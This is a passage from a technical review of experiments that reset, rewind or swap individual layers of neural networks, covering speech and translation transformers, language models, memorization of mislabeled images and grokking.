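The same layer can therefore have low module criticality and a large output change. In the ResNets of Zhang and colleagues, the final linear layer tolerated re-initialization but not re-randomization. If the training error also stays below the threshold after re-initialization, that layer's module criticality is zero, but its output change would be close to 100%.

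The studies also use different measures of success. Chatterji and colleagues predicted the gap between test and training error for networks that all had very low training error, so a small gap meant good performance on new images. An adversarially trained network that gets 45% of the validation images wrong could also have a small gap, because it may do almost as badly on the training images.

Calculating module criticality for the same fifty models would allow a direct comparison. This would require each model's initial weights and probably a higher threshold than the 10% training error that Chatterji and colleagues used. If a trained network's error exceeds the threshold, there may be no position on the line that meets the condition, which would leave its module criticality undefined.

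## Resets in transformers for speech, translation and text

Most current speech, translation and language models are transformers, and each of their layers has two main parts. Attention lets every position, such as a word or a short stretch of sound, take in information from other positions. It computes a query, a key and a value for each position, then gives each position an average of all the values, weighted by how well its query matches their keys. The feed-forward part is a small fully connected network that processes each position separately. Both parts have skip connections. Leaving out normalization, a layer with input $x$ computes

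$$u = x + \mathrm{Attention}(x), \qquad y = u + \mathrm{FeedForward}(u).$$

A transformer layer's input still reaches the next layer after a reset, as it does in a residual block. But transformer layers usually all have the same shape, so none is equivalent to the first block in a ResNet stage. Having the same shape also makes their distances from initialization easier to compare.

### Speech recognizers of three sizes

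The Conformer is a transformer for speech recognition with an added convolution module in every layer. In *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training*, Zhou, Guliani and colleagues trained Conformers of three sizes on Librispeech, a collection of about 960 hours of transcribed speech. They then reset one layer of the encoder at a time, including all its modules. The encoder is the part that processes the sound, and it holds most of the weights:

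| Model | Encoder layers | Weights per layer | Weights in whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConformerS | 16 | 0.5 million | 10.3 million |
| ConformerM | 16 | 1.6 million | 30.7 million |
| ConformerL | 17 | 6.3 million | 118.6 million |

Zhou and colleagues measured performance by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. All three models had ambient layers. Re-initialization usually gave a slightly lower error rate than re-randomization, but the pattern across layers was similar. Ambient Conformer layers therefore resemble ambient ResNet blocks, which work with any typical random weights. Zhou and colleagues suggest that skip connections may help in Conformers too. They used re-randomization for the rest of their experiments.

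Zhou and colleagues trained each model five times. Larger models had more ambient layers, and the set of ambient layers varied less between runs. In ConformerL, several layers could be re-randomized in any run with little change in error rate. Zhou and colleagues connect this with overparameterization, where a model has more weights than the task requires. Their comparison separates size from depth better than the one between ResNet18 and deeper ResNets, where depth could also explain the difference. The Conformers have almost the same number of layers, so one layer makes up about the same share of each encoder.

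They also re-randomized layers at various points during training. Early on, the ambient layers were spread throughout the model, and they separated clearly from the critical layers only later. Because each test kept the other layers as they were at that point in training, the result shows when the network came to depend on some layers more than others. Finding when a layer reached weights that the finished network could use would require rewinding.

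### Group normalization and batch normalization

ConformerL tolerated re-randomization better with group normalization than with batch normalization. Group normalization divides the features into groups and computes each group's mean and variance from the current input, so it needs no stored averages.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that batch normalization disrupts the formation of ambient layers. But the layers may be just as dispensable with batch normalization as without it, and the extra errors may come from normalization statistics that are out of date after a reset. Batch normalization also doesn't always hide the contrast between layers, since Zhang and colleagues still found a strong one in a ResNet50 that used it.

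### Churn and distance from initialization

Zhou and colleagues looked for a property of the weights that would identify ambient layers without any resets. For module $m$ in layer $l$ at training step $t$, they calculated what they call churn:

$$\frac{\|W^{m,l}(t)-W^{m,l}(0)\|_F}{\max_{l'}\|W^{m,l'}(t)-W^{m,l'}(0)\|_F}.$$

A module's churn is its Frobenius distance from initialization, divided by the largest such distance for the same kind of module in any layer. If modules of one kind moved 8, 9 and 10 units in three layers, their churn values are 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The values would be the same if each module had moved a tenth as far. Churn can therefore be used to compare layers, but not to tell whether attention moved further than convolution.

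In ConformerL, the attention modules in higher layers had greater churn and were more often critical. This pattern emerged during training, as did the separation between ambient and critical layers. The convolution modules had no such pattern.

This gives some support to distance as a predictor, and the test is fairer than the one on image classifiers because the layers are equal in size. But as with VGG16, the match may only reflect depth, since churn and criticality both increase with depth.

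The churn pattern was less distinct in ConformerM and absent in ConformerS, although both had ambient layers, which is evidence against a general rule. The resets also covered whole layers, while churn describes single modules. *Enabling On-Device Training of Speech Recognition Models with Federated Dropout* (Guliani, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports that attention holds only 19% of the weights in the largest model, compared with 60% in the feed-forward parts. A critical upper layer may therefore owe its importance to a module other than attention. Zhou and colleagues propose testing the modules separately.

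### Using ambient layers to save memory

Both speech papers also tested whether knowing which layers are ambient is useful in practice. In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model on their own data, and a server combines the updates. Federated dropout makes these copies smaller by removing some units from each layer, with a different selection each round.

Zhou and colleagues first trained a Conformer on 373,000 hours of speech from several sources. They then simulated federated training on short recordings, which the first stage had left out, and removed half the units from selected layers:

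| Layers with dropout | Weights removed | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 most critical | 8% | 6.9 |
| 2 most ambient | 9% | 6.3 |
| 3 most critical | 9% | 7.0 |
| 3 most ambient | 10% | 6.5 |
| 4 most critical | 10% | 7.3 |
| 4 most ambient | 12% | 6.6 |
| All, at a rate of 20% | 11% | 6.6 |

Dropping units from the four most ambient layers instead of the four most critical ones lowered the error rate from 7.3 to 6.6, even though it removed more weights. So the resets identified layers that could also be trained further with fewer units. Uniform dropout across all layers reached the same 6.6 with only slightly more weights, so the advantage of selecting layers was small.

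Guliani and colleagues found similarly small gains on medium-length recordings. Extra dropout in ambient layers matched the error rate of uniform 10% dropout with 1.5% fewer weights. Compared with uniform 20% dropout, it lowered the error rate by a relative 2% at the same model size.

### Which parts of a translation model are critical

Resetting whole layers can't show whether attention or the feed-forward part matters more. Wang and Tu (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, tested the parts separately in models that translate English into German or French. The encoder reads the English sentence, and the decoder writes the translation one word at a time. Each has six layers, and every layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Decoder layers also have a second attention part, encoder-attention, which takes in information from the English sentence, so the model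 has 30 components.

They scored each component in two ways. For the first score, they replaced its output with zeros and measured the drop in BLEU, a measure of how closely translations match human ones. They capped the drop at 10% of the full model's BLEU, so a component gets the same importance whether removing it lowers BLEU by 3 points or ruins the translation.

The second score uses the straight line of Chatterji and colleagues, again with the trained weights at $\alpha = 1$. The score is the smallest $\alpha$ at which BLEU stays within half a point of the full model's. Unlike module criticality, it doesn't include noise or the distance that the component moved. It measures what fraction of the movement the model needs, so it doesn't test whether components that moved further matter more.

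The two scores mostly agreed. The decoder's feed-forward parts were the most important, and its self-attention parts, which combine information from the words already translated, were the least important. Encoder components mattered more in the lower layers, while the decoder's encoder-attention mattered more in the upper layers. These conclusions held with two other random seeds, with twelve layers and with wider layers.

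The main difference between the tests' results was in the feed-forward parts of the bottom decoder layers. Zeroing their output or returning them fully to their initial weights did a lot of damage, but translation was good again from about $\alpha = 0.3$. (The paper writes 3, which presumably counts tenths.) The model therefore needed what these components had learned, but it could do without roughly the last 70% of their movement along the line from initial to trained weights, which a full reset alone would not have shown.

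Models had fewer unimportant components when they were trained on more data or with a lower rate of ordinary dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The effect of data fits the finding that image classifiers have fewer ambient layers when trained on harder tasks.

Wang and Tu could identify most of the important components by the third or fourth epoch, but not at initialization. This seems earlier than the separation in Conformers, but the findings may be compatible, because a few components can stand out early while the rest take much longer to separate. The studies also used different units and interventions.

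Wang and Tu argue that the unimportant components had not simply failed to train. As evidence, they measure how faithfully signals pass through each component, where a value near 1 means the signal neither grows nor shrinks. For most types of component, the value hardly differed between layers, so it couldn't explain why some layers mattered more. But in the decoder's self-attention, it fell from 0.93 in the bottom layer to 0.15 in the top one for German. They attribute this drop to the mask that hides later words from the decoder. The check is therefore least conclusive for the decoder's self-attention, which contains the least important components.

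They could also remove three or four components together without loss, but removing more did significant harm. They trained a new model from scratch without the seven least important components, all in the decoder. It scored 27.60 for German, compared with 27.56 for the full model, and 40.40 for French, compared with 40.75. The full model came to depend on at least some of these components during training, even though a model trained without them did almost as well.

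Finally, Wang and Tu re-initialized the unimportant components and trained the whole model for another 20,000 steps. This improved BLEU by 0.17 points for German and 0.40 for French compared with the same amount of extra training without the reset. Both gains are smaller than the half-point drop they count as significant.

### Randomized layers in language models

Language models can also tolerate the loss of single layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletion experiment of Veit and colleagues on a transformer. Only the first layer was crucial; deleting any other barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

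*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* resets layers in the pretrained language models GPT-2 (127 million weights) and GPT-2 Large (774 million). It treats each weight matrix as a layer and re-randomizes each one ten times. The effect on perplexity was often negligible.

The paper then compares performance after each reset with $\alpha$, here the exponent of a power law fitted to the squared singular values of the matrix. It tests a theory that well-trained layers have an $\alpha$ between 2 and 6. The average rank correlation between $\alpha$ and performance was only −0.04 in GPT-2 and −0.13 in GPT-2 Large, and many harmless replacements had an $\alpha$ far outside the predicted range.

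This exponent doesn't measure how far a layer's weights moved, so the result doesn't show whether layers that moved further matter more. The initial weights of the GPT-2 models were unavailable for the study, which ruled out both re-initialization and measuring that distance. The paper reports both kinds of reset on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, and reaches the same conclusion about $\alpha$.

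Random replacements can also differ in how much of the weights' original order they preserve. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) groups similar weights to share one value, then changes these values inside a single layer. In all three models and at all four depths it tested, scrambling the order of the values did more damage than changing them while preserving their order. Order-preserving changes in middle and late layers raised perplexity by at most 10%. These changes also usually keep the weights closer to their trained values, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of order from the effect of how far the weights move.

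Early layers were generally the most sensitive, but the largest collapse the paper highlights came from a late layer. Scrambling layer 28 of SmolLM2, a small language model, raised perplexity to 665,943.

Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, tested all 30 layers of a SmolLM2 model with 135 million weights by replacing each layer's weights with the average of its two neighbours' weights. Perplexity, originally 22.6, at least doubled for nine layers. It rose most for layer 11 (counting from zero), to about 635 times the original value. For most of the others, it rose by less than 30%.

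Each replacement averages what the neighbouring layers learned, so it is not a reset to untrained weights. Averaging also changes the size of the weights, because the average of two unrelated matrices of equal size is about 71% as large as either. The first and last layers have just one neighbour each, so their reported increase of 0% probably means he left them unchanged. When he added random noise to the last layer instead, perplexity rose to 1,289.

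Wietrzykowski calls layers 14 and 17 "anti-layers" because adding noise to their weights lowered perplexity, to 19.4 and 18.5 respectively. He takes this to confirm that the model works better with random weights there than with trained ones. But the noise was only half as large as the spread of each layer's own weights, so the layers kept much of what they had learned. Replacing layer 14 with the average of its neighbours made the model slightly worse, and doing the same for layer 17 improved it by only 0.6%. He measured perplexity on ten sentences, too few to establish such small differences, and acknowledges that the results may not hold for other tasks or larger models.

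A model's tolerance of single changes is again a poor guide to its tolerance of several at once. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed six randomly chosen layers from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 24-layer transformer, and perplexity rose about 640,000-fold on average. That average may depend heavily on which layers were sampled. In the same experiment on a hybrid model, which combines two kinds of attention, the standard deviation was about twice the mean because some samples included critical early layers.

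## Resetting layers of networks trained on wrong labels

The resets described so far measure overall performance, which reflects both the general patterns a network has learned and what it has memorized about individual examples. To separate the two, researchers give some training images random labels, so a photograph of a cat might be labeled "ship". Because the network can't infer this label from other images, it can reproduce it only by memorizing that image. Accuracy on these images, scored against their wrong labels, therefore measures memorization.

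Networks usually learn wrong labels later than correct ones. In the fully connected networks of *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), memorization began around epoch 10 to 12 and was half complete by about epoch 18 to 23. At epoch 5, networks trained with 20% corrupted labels still assigned 96% of the mislabeled examples to their original class. A checkpoint from this early contains general knowledge but few memorized labels, so it is useful for resets.

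Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, explain the delay with the gradient. For the final-layer weight $w_{\alpha\beta}$ that connects feature $\beta$ to class $\alpha$, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{\alpha\beta}} = -\big\langle P_L(\alpha|x)\,(\phi_\beta(x)-\bar\phi_\beta)\big\rangle + \big\langle P_M(\alpha|x)\,(\phi_\beta(x)-\bar\phi_\beta)\big\rangle.$$

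Here $\phi_\beta(x)$ is the feature's value for image $x$, $\bar\phi_\beta$ is its average, and the angle brackets denote an average over the training set. $P_L$ is 1 if the image has label $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise, and $P_M$ is the probability the network gives to that class. At the start, the network gives every class about the same probability, so the second term almost vanishes. The first term sums the differences between the images labelled $\alpha$ and the average image. Real cats differ from the average in similar ways, so their differences add up, while those of images randomly labelled "cat" mostly cancel out. If half the labels in CIFAR-100 are random, each class has about 250 randomly labelled images, and the average of their differences is about $1/\sqrt{250}$, or 6%, of the size of a typical image's difference. The first updates therefore mainly follow the correct labels.

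Networks don't always fit correct labels before wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks fitted wrong labels first on arithmetic tasks when every update used the whole training set, and that a three-layer network did the same on MNIST. Researchers who rely on wrong labels being fitted later to determine when learning happens therefore need to check that this order holds in their own networks.

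### The case for the last layers

Stephenson and colleagues measured how easily flat boundaries could separate the classes at each layer of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 with half the labels random. When they grouped the mislabeled images by their random labels, the groups became much easier to separate only in the last layers. Separability of the same images by true class had hardly changed in the early layers since the epoch with the best test accuracy, but the last layers now mixed the true classes. If memorization happens in the last layers, undoing their late training should restore good performance on new images.

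They tested this by rewinding one layer at a time to its weights from many epochs. In VGG-16, they rewound the final convolution and left the three linear layers after it at their final weights. The resulting network had more than 90% of the test accuracy of the best complete network from any point in training. In AlexNet, an older convolutional network, rewinding the last layer recovered a significant part of the lost test accuracy. In ResNet18, rewinding either of the last two layers had an effect. The paper's abstract describes reverting the "final few" layers, but these experiments rewound individual layers.

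Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, reached a similar view without resets. At each layer, they classified an image by a vote among the 30 training images with the most similar activations. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this vote always agrees with the network's final answer. In a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% random labels, the early layers grouped many mislabeled images with their original class, and the later layers grouped them with their assigned one. During training, the network's answers for these images also changed from the original class to the assigned one. The network also tended to learn images with a greater prediction depth later.

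This shows where the wrong label becomes readable, but the network may store the information needed to produce that label in other layers. Early layers could move an image most of the way toward its assigned class without changing the vote, and the late layer where the vote changes would then appear responsible for the whole move.

In *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on noisy CIFAR-10 labels for different numbers of epochs. They then kept the layers up to a chosen depth, reinitialized the rest and trained those on clean data. Features from later layers were best after fewer epochs of noisy training and deteriorated more afterwards. However, later layers may look more sensitive partly because fewer retrained layers follow them to compensate for any damage. Keeping the first 17 layers leaves only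 one to retrain, compared with nine when the first nine are kept.

The result was still useful in practice. Bai and colleagues trained the lower layers for 25 epochs, then the last block for 7 and the final layer for 5. With half the labels corrupted, test accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 70.8% when they stopped training all the layers at the same time.

### Scoring clean and mislabeled images separately

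Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, challenged the view that memorization happens in the last layers. They trained a ResNet-9, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, which applies transformer layers to patches of an image. In the main experiments, they changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels to a wrong class and trained for 50 epochs. They repeated the tests with 5% and 20% wrong labels, and also on MNIST and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

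They rewound each layer of ResNet-9 to every saved epoch. In ResNet-50 they rewound one stage at a time, and in the vision transformer they rewound one transformer block at a time. After each reset, they measured accuracy separately on the clean and the mislabeled training images.

Rewinding the final layers had little effect on the mislabeled images. The critical layers varied with the network and the task. In ResNet-50, for example, the third stage mattered most on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. Layers that were critical for mislabeled images were also critical for clean ones, so errors on mislabeled images after a reset could mean that the reset had removed something needed for every image.

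The complete network's accuracy on mislabeled images stayed below 20% until about epoch 30. Maini and colleagues could nevertheless rewind individual layers to checkpoints before epoch 30 without losing the memorized labels. (Elsewhere they say the network learned these labels between epochs 10 and 30. If so, only rewinds to about epoch 10 or earlier clearly go back to a time before memorization.)

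### Why a network's learning date is not a layer's

When one layer returns to epoch 20, the other layers keep everything they have memorized since. The invented four-layer example from the section on joint resets shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an image's wrong label has a margin of −5 before training, and each layer eventually adds 3. If each layer has added only 1 by epoch 20, the complete network at that epoch has a margin of

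$$-5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = -1,$$

so it doesn't yet give the wrong label. Rewinding one layer of the finished network to epoch 20 gives

$$-5 + 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 5,$$

and the memorized label survives. It would even survive a return to epoch 0, with a margin of 4. All four layers helped to memorize the image, and all of them were still changing after epoch 20, but a test of single layers would date each one to before training began.

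The complete network's date is the point in training when its layers can first do the task together. Rewinding dates a layer to the earliest point when its weights, combined with the final weights of the other layers, can do the task. An early date for a layer may mean that it plays no part in memorization, or that the other layers make up for what it lacks.

### Retraining one layer on clean images

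Maini and colleagues added a control experiment because the layers' different learning speeds could also affect the rewinding results. They reset one layer of a trained ResNet-9 to its initial weights and froze the weights of the other layers. They then trained the reset layer for up to 20 epochs on only clean images and tested the network on the mislabeled images. The batch normalization averages could update during this training, so outdated averages are less of a problem than after a simple reset.

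If the network still gives the mislabeled images their wrong labels, the information must come from the frozen layers, because the retrained layer was not trained on those images. The layer's original weights were therefore redundant for memorization. If the network no longer gives the wrong labels, the experiment does not show where it stored them. Many settings of the layer's weights can fit the clean images, and training may have found one that doesn't work with the information memorized in the other layers.

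For most layers of ResNet-9, including the last few, retraining on clean images brought accuracy on the mislabeled ones to nearly 100%. Layers 4 and 5 were the exceptions. On MNIST, accuracy rose above 70% while layer 5 was retraining, but ended below 10%. The peak shows that layer 5 was largely redundant, because its weights then came only from clean images and the network still gave most of the wrong labels. The later fall shows that further training on clean images can move the layer to a solution that no longer works with the stored labels.

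In their appendix, Maini and colleagues nevertheless describe layers 4 and 5 as "important for memorization". Their own reasoning doesn't support this, because a failed retraining can't show that a layer is important.

They also tried the experiment with correctly labeled but atypical images, which networks tend to misclassify unless they train on them. When any one layer was retrained on typical images alone, the network still reached high accuracy on the atypical ones. This is weaker evidence about memorization, because a network may recognize some correctly labeled atypical images from general patterns.

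As with simple resets, layers that each pass this test alone may not be redundant together, because each test leaves the memories in all the other layers intact.

### Which layers the wrong labels change

Mislabeled images might still influence the last layers most during training. To check this, Maini and colleagues used a method they call gradient accounting. For every layer, they computed one gradient from the clean images and another from the mislabeled images, then divided the length of each by the square root of the number of weights in the layer.

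In ResNet-9, the mislabeled and clean images influenced every layer about equally, although there were nine times as many clean images. Across the three networks, three datasets and three shares of wrong labels, no layer, including the last, was influenced much more by the mislabeled images than by the clean ones.

For most of epochs 10 to 30, the two gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity below −0.75 at every layer, so much of their effect cancelled out. Maini and colleagues take this as evidence that learning wrong labels interferes with learning correct ones.

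Gradient measurements give another reason not to infer a layer's importance from how much training changed it. Mislabeled images influenced the weights of every layer of ResNet-9, but most layers worked just as well for memorization after retraining without those images. Stephenson and colleagues also found that the early layers of VGG-16 didn't have unusually small gradients, even though their measurements showed little memorization there. However, gradients measure influence at each step, while the total distance a layer moves also depends on how much successive steps cancel out.

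Maini and colleagues then looked for individual neurons or convolutional channels that they could switch off to change the network's answer for an image. Switching off about 5 was enough for an average mislabeled image, compared with about 16 for a clean one. For both kinds of image, these neurons or channels were scattered over many layers.

### Can both sides be right?

The two rewinding studies differ in more than their conclusions:

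| | Stephenson and colleagues | Maini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | VGG-16, AlexNet, ResNet18 | ResNet-9, ResNet-50, vision transformer |
| Main dataset | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
| Random labels | 50% in the main example | 10% in the main experiments |
| Training | Up to 1,000 epochs with Adam | 50 epochs with stochastic gradient descent |
| Rewound at once | One layer | One layer, stage or transformer block |
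| Accuracy measured on | All training images; test images | Clean and mislabeled training images separately |
| Effect of rewinding late layers | Test accuracy recovers | Memorized labels mostly survive |

Both results could be true of the same network. Suppose late training of the final convolution lowers a test image's margin for its true class from 2 to −1. Rewinding that layer corrects the answer. The same late training may have raised a mislabeled training image's margin for its wrong label from 4 to 7. Rewinding lowers that margin back to 4, which is still positive, so the network still gives the memorized label. Test accuracy can therefore recover even if the network still gives every label it memorized.

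One result from Stephenson and colleagues fits this account. When they scored the whole training set, the deeper layers reached their final accuracy at earlier rewind epochs than the early layers did. Half the labels in this set are random, so a network can't score highly on it without having memorized them. But this doesn't show whether the network still reproduced those labels at the rewind epochs where test accuracy recovered. Scoring the mislabeled images separately after rewinding VGG-16's final convolution would show whether it did.

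The difference may also be real. A network that has to memorize half of a 100-class dataset might use its late layers differently from one that memorizes a tenth of a 10-class dataset. The experiments differ in too many conditions to show which of them matters.

### Text classifiers and later evidence

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, applied the retraining test to four language models with 12 transformer layers each. They fine-tuned the models on 12 text classification tasks with 15% of the labels wrong, then reset layers to their pretrained weights and retrained them on clean examples. In a second test, they replaced layers with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

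Changing one layer usually caused less than 15% as much forgetting as changing all twelve. In the two tasks examined most closely, removing the memorized labels completely required changing 7 to 10 layers. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones, although late layers were more involved in tasks where the models generalized well.

Dankers and Titov also tested the methods on models in which they had restricted memorization to two known layers. Retraining and replacement identified those layers almost perfectly. Methods based on gradients or on reading labels from the activations chose a correct layer first only a little over 60% of the time. The test favoured retraining and replacement because it acted on whole layers, as both methods do, by freezing them. Even so, the result is a reason to trust resets more than activations when the two locate memorization in different layers.

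The two might disagree because a mislabeled example's activations moved gradually toward its assigned class, starting in the first layers. Replacing early layers can stop this movement before it has gone far, but the wrong label becomes readable only near the end of the movement.

Recent studies of activations still find memorized labels at greater depth. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models trained on reasoning tasks with some wrong answers first computed results related to the correct answer, and the memorized wrong answer appeared in higher layers. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Becker, Konrad and colleagues trained a vision transformer on correct ImageNet labels and added small classifiers that tried to predict an unrelated random label for each image. These classifiers could predict almost none of the labels from the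 first transformer layer, but their accuracy rose with depth. Both studies concern where information can be read from the activations, so they don't contradict the finding that most single layers are redundant for memorization.

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, show that networks that memorize wrong labels also retain much information useful for classifying new images. They trained image classifiers on partly random labels and then built a new classifier from the activations at each layer, without changing the network's weights. In all but one setting, the new classifier for at least one layer was significantly more accurate on test images than the network itself. Rewinding a late layer can therefore restore test accuracy because the layers below it still carry information about the true classes. (Their summary of the earlier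 rewinding experiment mistakenly attributes the recovery to early layers instead of late ones.)

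## Moving layers between checkpoints to date a transition

Networks trained on partly wrong labels usually learn general patterns first and memorize afterwards. In grokking, the network memorizes its training examples first. Its training accuracy reaches 100% while its accuracy on new examples stays low until much later, when it rises, often steeply.

Grokking is one kind of sudden transition, in which performance barely changes for many training steps and then improves within relatively few. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) examines it in a small transformer that learned addition with remainders. Nanda, Chan and colleagues divided the network's training into three phases: memorization, the formation of a general method, and a cleanup in which weight decay removes what the network memorized.

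As with memorized labels, some layers may reach usable weights long before the whole network performs well. Combining layers from different checkpoints can help identify these layers.

### Rewinding and swapping forward

Let $t$ be a checkpoint from before the end of the transition. There are two ways to mix it with the final network:

- Rewinding layer $d$ gives $(\theta_1^T, \dots, \theta_d^t, \dots, \theta_D^T)$. This tests whether the final network needs the changes that layer $d$ went through after checkpoint $t$.
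- A forward swap gives $(\theta_1^t, \dots, \theta_d^T, \dots, \theta_D^t)$. This tests whether the rest of the earlier network could already use the finished layer.

Neither involves further training. Together, they have four possible outcomes:

| | Forward swap improves the earlier network | Forward swap doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Rewinding damages the final network | The rest of the network was ready at $t$, and this layer was what it lacked | The final network needs the layer's later changes, but they only work together with later changes elsewhere |
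| Rewinding does little harm | The later changes in this layer and those in the rest of the network can each produce the improvement alone | The layer was ready by $t$, or the network hardly uses it, and the transition came from changes elsewhere |

A forward swap can be misleading on its own, because several layers may each look like the missing piece. In the invented four-layer example used for mislabeled images, the margin is −5 before training, and each layer has added 1 by epoch 20 and 3 by the end. The network at epoch 20 has a margin of −1. Swapping in any one finished layer gives

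$$-5 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1,$$

so the network now gives the answer it learned only later. Rewinding any one layer of the final network to epoch 20 lowers the margin from 7 to 5, which does no harm. Each layer would therefore seem both sufficient for the transition and unnecessary for it, although all four contributed equally.

In this linear example, the forward swap raises the margin by 2 and the rewind lowers it by 2, because both exchange the same two versions of one layer. If the two changes differ in size in a real network, the layer's effect depends on what the other layers have learned.

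Every forward swap of a group of layers is also a rewind of the remaining layers. In a three-layer network, putting the finished layers 1 and 3 into checkpoint $t$ produces the same network as rewinding layer 2 of the finished network to $t$. A forward swap that replaces most of a network therefore mainly tests the few layers it leaves unchanged.

A failed combination is less informative than a successful one, because a layer's units may come to represent different features between two checkpoints. Layers from different times may then fail to work together, even if each already contains something useful.

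### Swapping layers in a network that groks

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 and 50 give 37. The network has four main parts:

- an embedding, which turns each number or symbol into a vector with 64 entries;
- an attention part with four heads;
- a feed-forward part made of two linear layers, Linear 1 and Linear 2, with 512 units between them;
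- a decoder, which turns the resulting vector into a score for each possible answer.

They used 4,000 sums for training and another 2,000 for testing. Training accuracy was almost perfect by about step 800, when test accuracy was still close to zero. Test accuracy reached 100% at step 1,939, and they stopped training there.

Eichin and colleagues first calculated influence scores, which divide the changes in the network's predictions into contributions from individual weights, training examples and training steps. The decoder had the most influence during memorization. The influence of attention and the linear layers peaked next, and the embedding began to matter only as the general method formed. They concluded that the intermediate layers learned a representation of the sums, and that the embedding and decoder later aligned with it.

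The researchers acknowledge that influence scores don't establish causes, so they also swapped layers from the final network into earlier checkpoints. Swapping in the embedding, Linear 2 and decoder raised accuracy by over 15%, while other combinations lowered it. This swap also removed some of the regular errors, in which the wrong answers formed a repeating pattern relative to the correct ones.

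This swap leaves attention and Linear 1 at their earlier weights, which is the same as rewinding those two layers together in the final network. The improvement suggests that the two layers already computed something useful, which the final outer layers could use better than the earlier outer layers could. It doesn't show that the two layers were finished, because that would require the mixed network to perform about as well as the final one. Eichin and colleagues describe the intermediate layers at these checkpoints as not yet fully general.

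Other training runs started with some layers from the finished network and the rest random. When attention and Linear 1 came from the finished network, the new network generalized within 200 steps and skipped the usual memorization phase. Using only attention from the finished network had the same effect. Layers from step 1,539, which is 400 steps before the end, also led to rapid generalization, but final accuracy was slightly lower.

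Swapping in finished outer layers improved the earlier checkpoints, but starting with finished attention was enough to speed up a new run. The results probably differ because the other layers can adapt in a new run. After a swap, an early decoder may be unable to use the features that finished attention produces, whereas a decoder that is still training can learn to use them. The new runs therefore identify layers that take a long time to learn, and the swaps identify layers that lagged behind the others at a particular checkpoint. Both results fit the proposed order, in which attention learns a useful representation and the outer layers then adjust to it.

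### Training with finished attention

Starting with any trained component might speed up training a little, so the effect of attention needs to be compared with that of other components. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) makes this comparison on a different task. The network reads 16 random numbers, repeats the first, and then gives the sum of each neighbouring pair, subtracting 17 if the sum is 17 or more. For example, 5, 14, 6 becomes 5, 2, 3.

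The model is a transformer with one layer and one attention head, trained on 256 new sequences at every step. Its loss stays on a plateau and then drops suddenly, but this is not grokking, because there is no fixed training set to memorize. During the plateau, the network gets the first number right but tends to repeat the same answer at the other positions.

To follow the attention part during training, Gopalani and Hu measured how much of the attention goes to the numbers needed for each answer:

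$$\mathrm{APM} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}|A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)}|A_{ij}|}.$$

Here, $A_{ij}$ is the attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $\Omega$ is the set of useful pairs. The share of attention on useful pairs rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training. It had already increased noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss was barely falling, so attention was improving before performance noticeably improved.

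They then fixed some components at their final values from a normal run and trained the rest from random weights:

| Components fixed at their final values | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Long plateau |
| Embeddings, and the weights for attention queries and keys | No significant plateau |
| Embeddings, and all attention weights | No significant plateau, slightly faster learning |
| Feed-forward layers | Plateau remains |
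| Embeddings and output layer | Plateau remains |

The runs with finished attention also needed finished embeddings, because the queries and keys are computed from them. But finished embeddings didn't help without finished attention, even with a finished output layer, so the attention weights must have made the difference.

In another experiment, Gopalani and Hu left all the weights free to train but multiplied the attention at the useful positions by 10 from the first step, and the network learned faster. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made the plateau longer. This supports their conclusion that learning where to attend is a major bottleneck. The experiments don't show when the attention weights became good enough, though. To find out, one could put the finished feed-forward and output layers into checkpoints from the plateau, without further training.

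*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a related result for natural language. If the attention scores of enough selected heads are copied from a checkpoint after a capability appeared into one from before, the earlier checkpoint performs as well as the later one.

Query and key weights from the finished network may produce the wrong scores when they receive an earlier network's signals. Copying the scores themselves avoids this problem. But the scores in a deep network also depend on what the lower layers have learned. The result therefore shows that the earlier network could use the later attention patterns, but not which layers had to change to produce them.

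### Learning to translate words

*Copy First, Translate Later* (Körner, Matveev and colleagues, 2026) follows a more gradual transition in a language model with 1.7 billion weights and 24 layers. The researchers trained the model on 37 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in nine languages and saved 200 checkpoints. They tested each checkpoint on translating single words between all pairs of languages, with five examples in the prompt. Because the model generated its own answers, they could also count how often it copied a word instead of translating it.

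Early in training, the model often copied the word it was supposed to translate, or one of the examples. After about 11 billion tokens, it began to translate words that share no tokens with their translations. Copying then declined, and accuracy reached 32.1% by the end of training.

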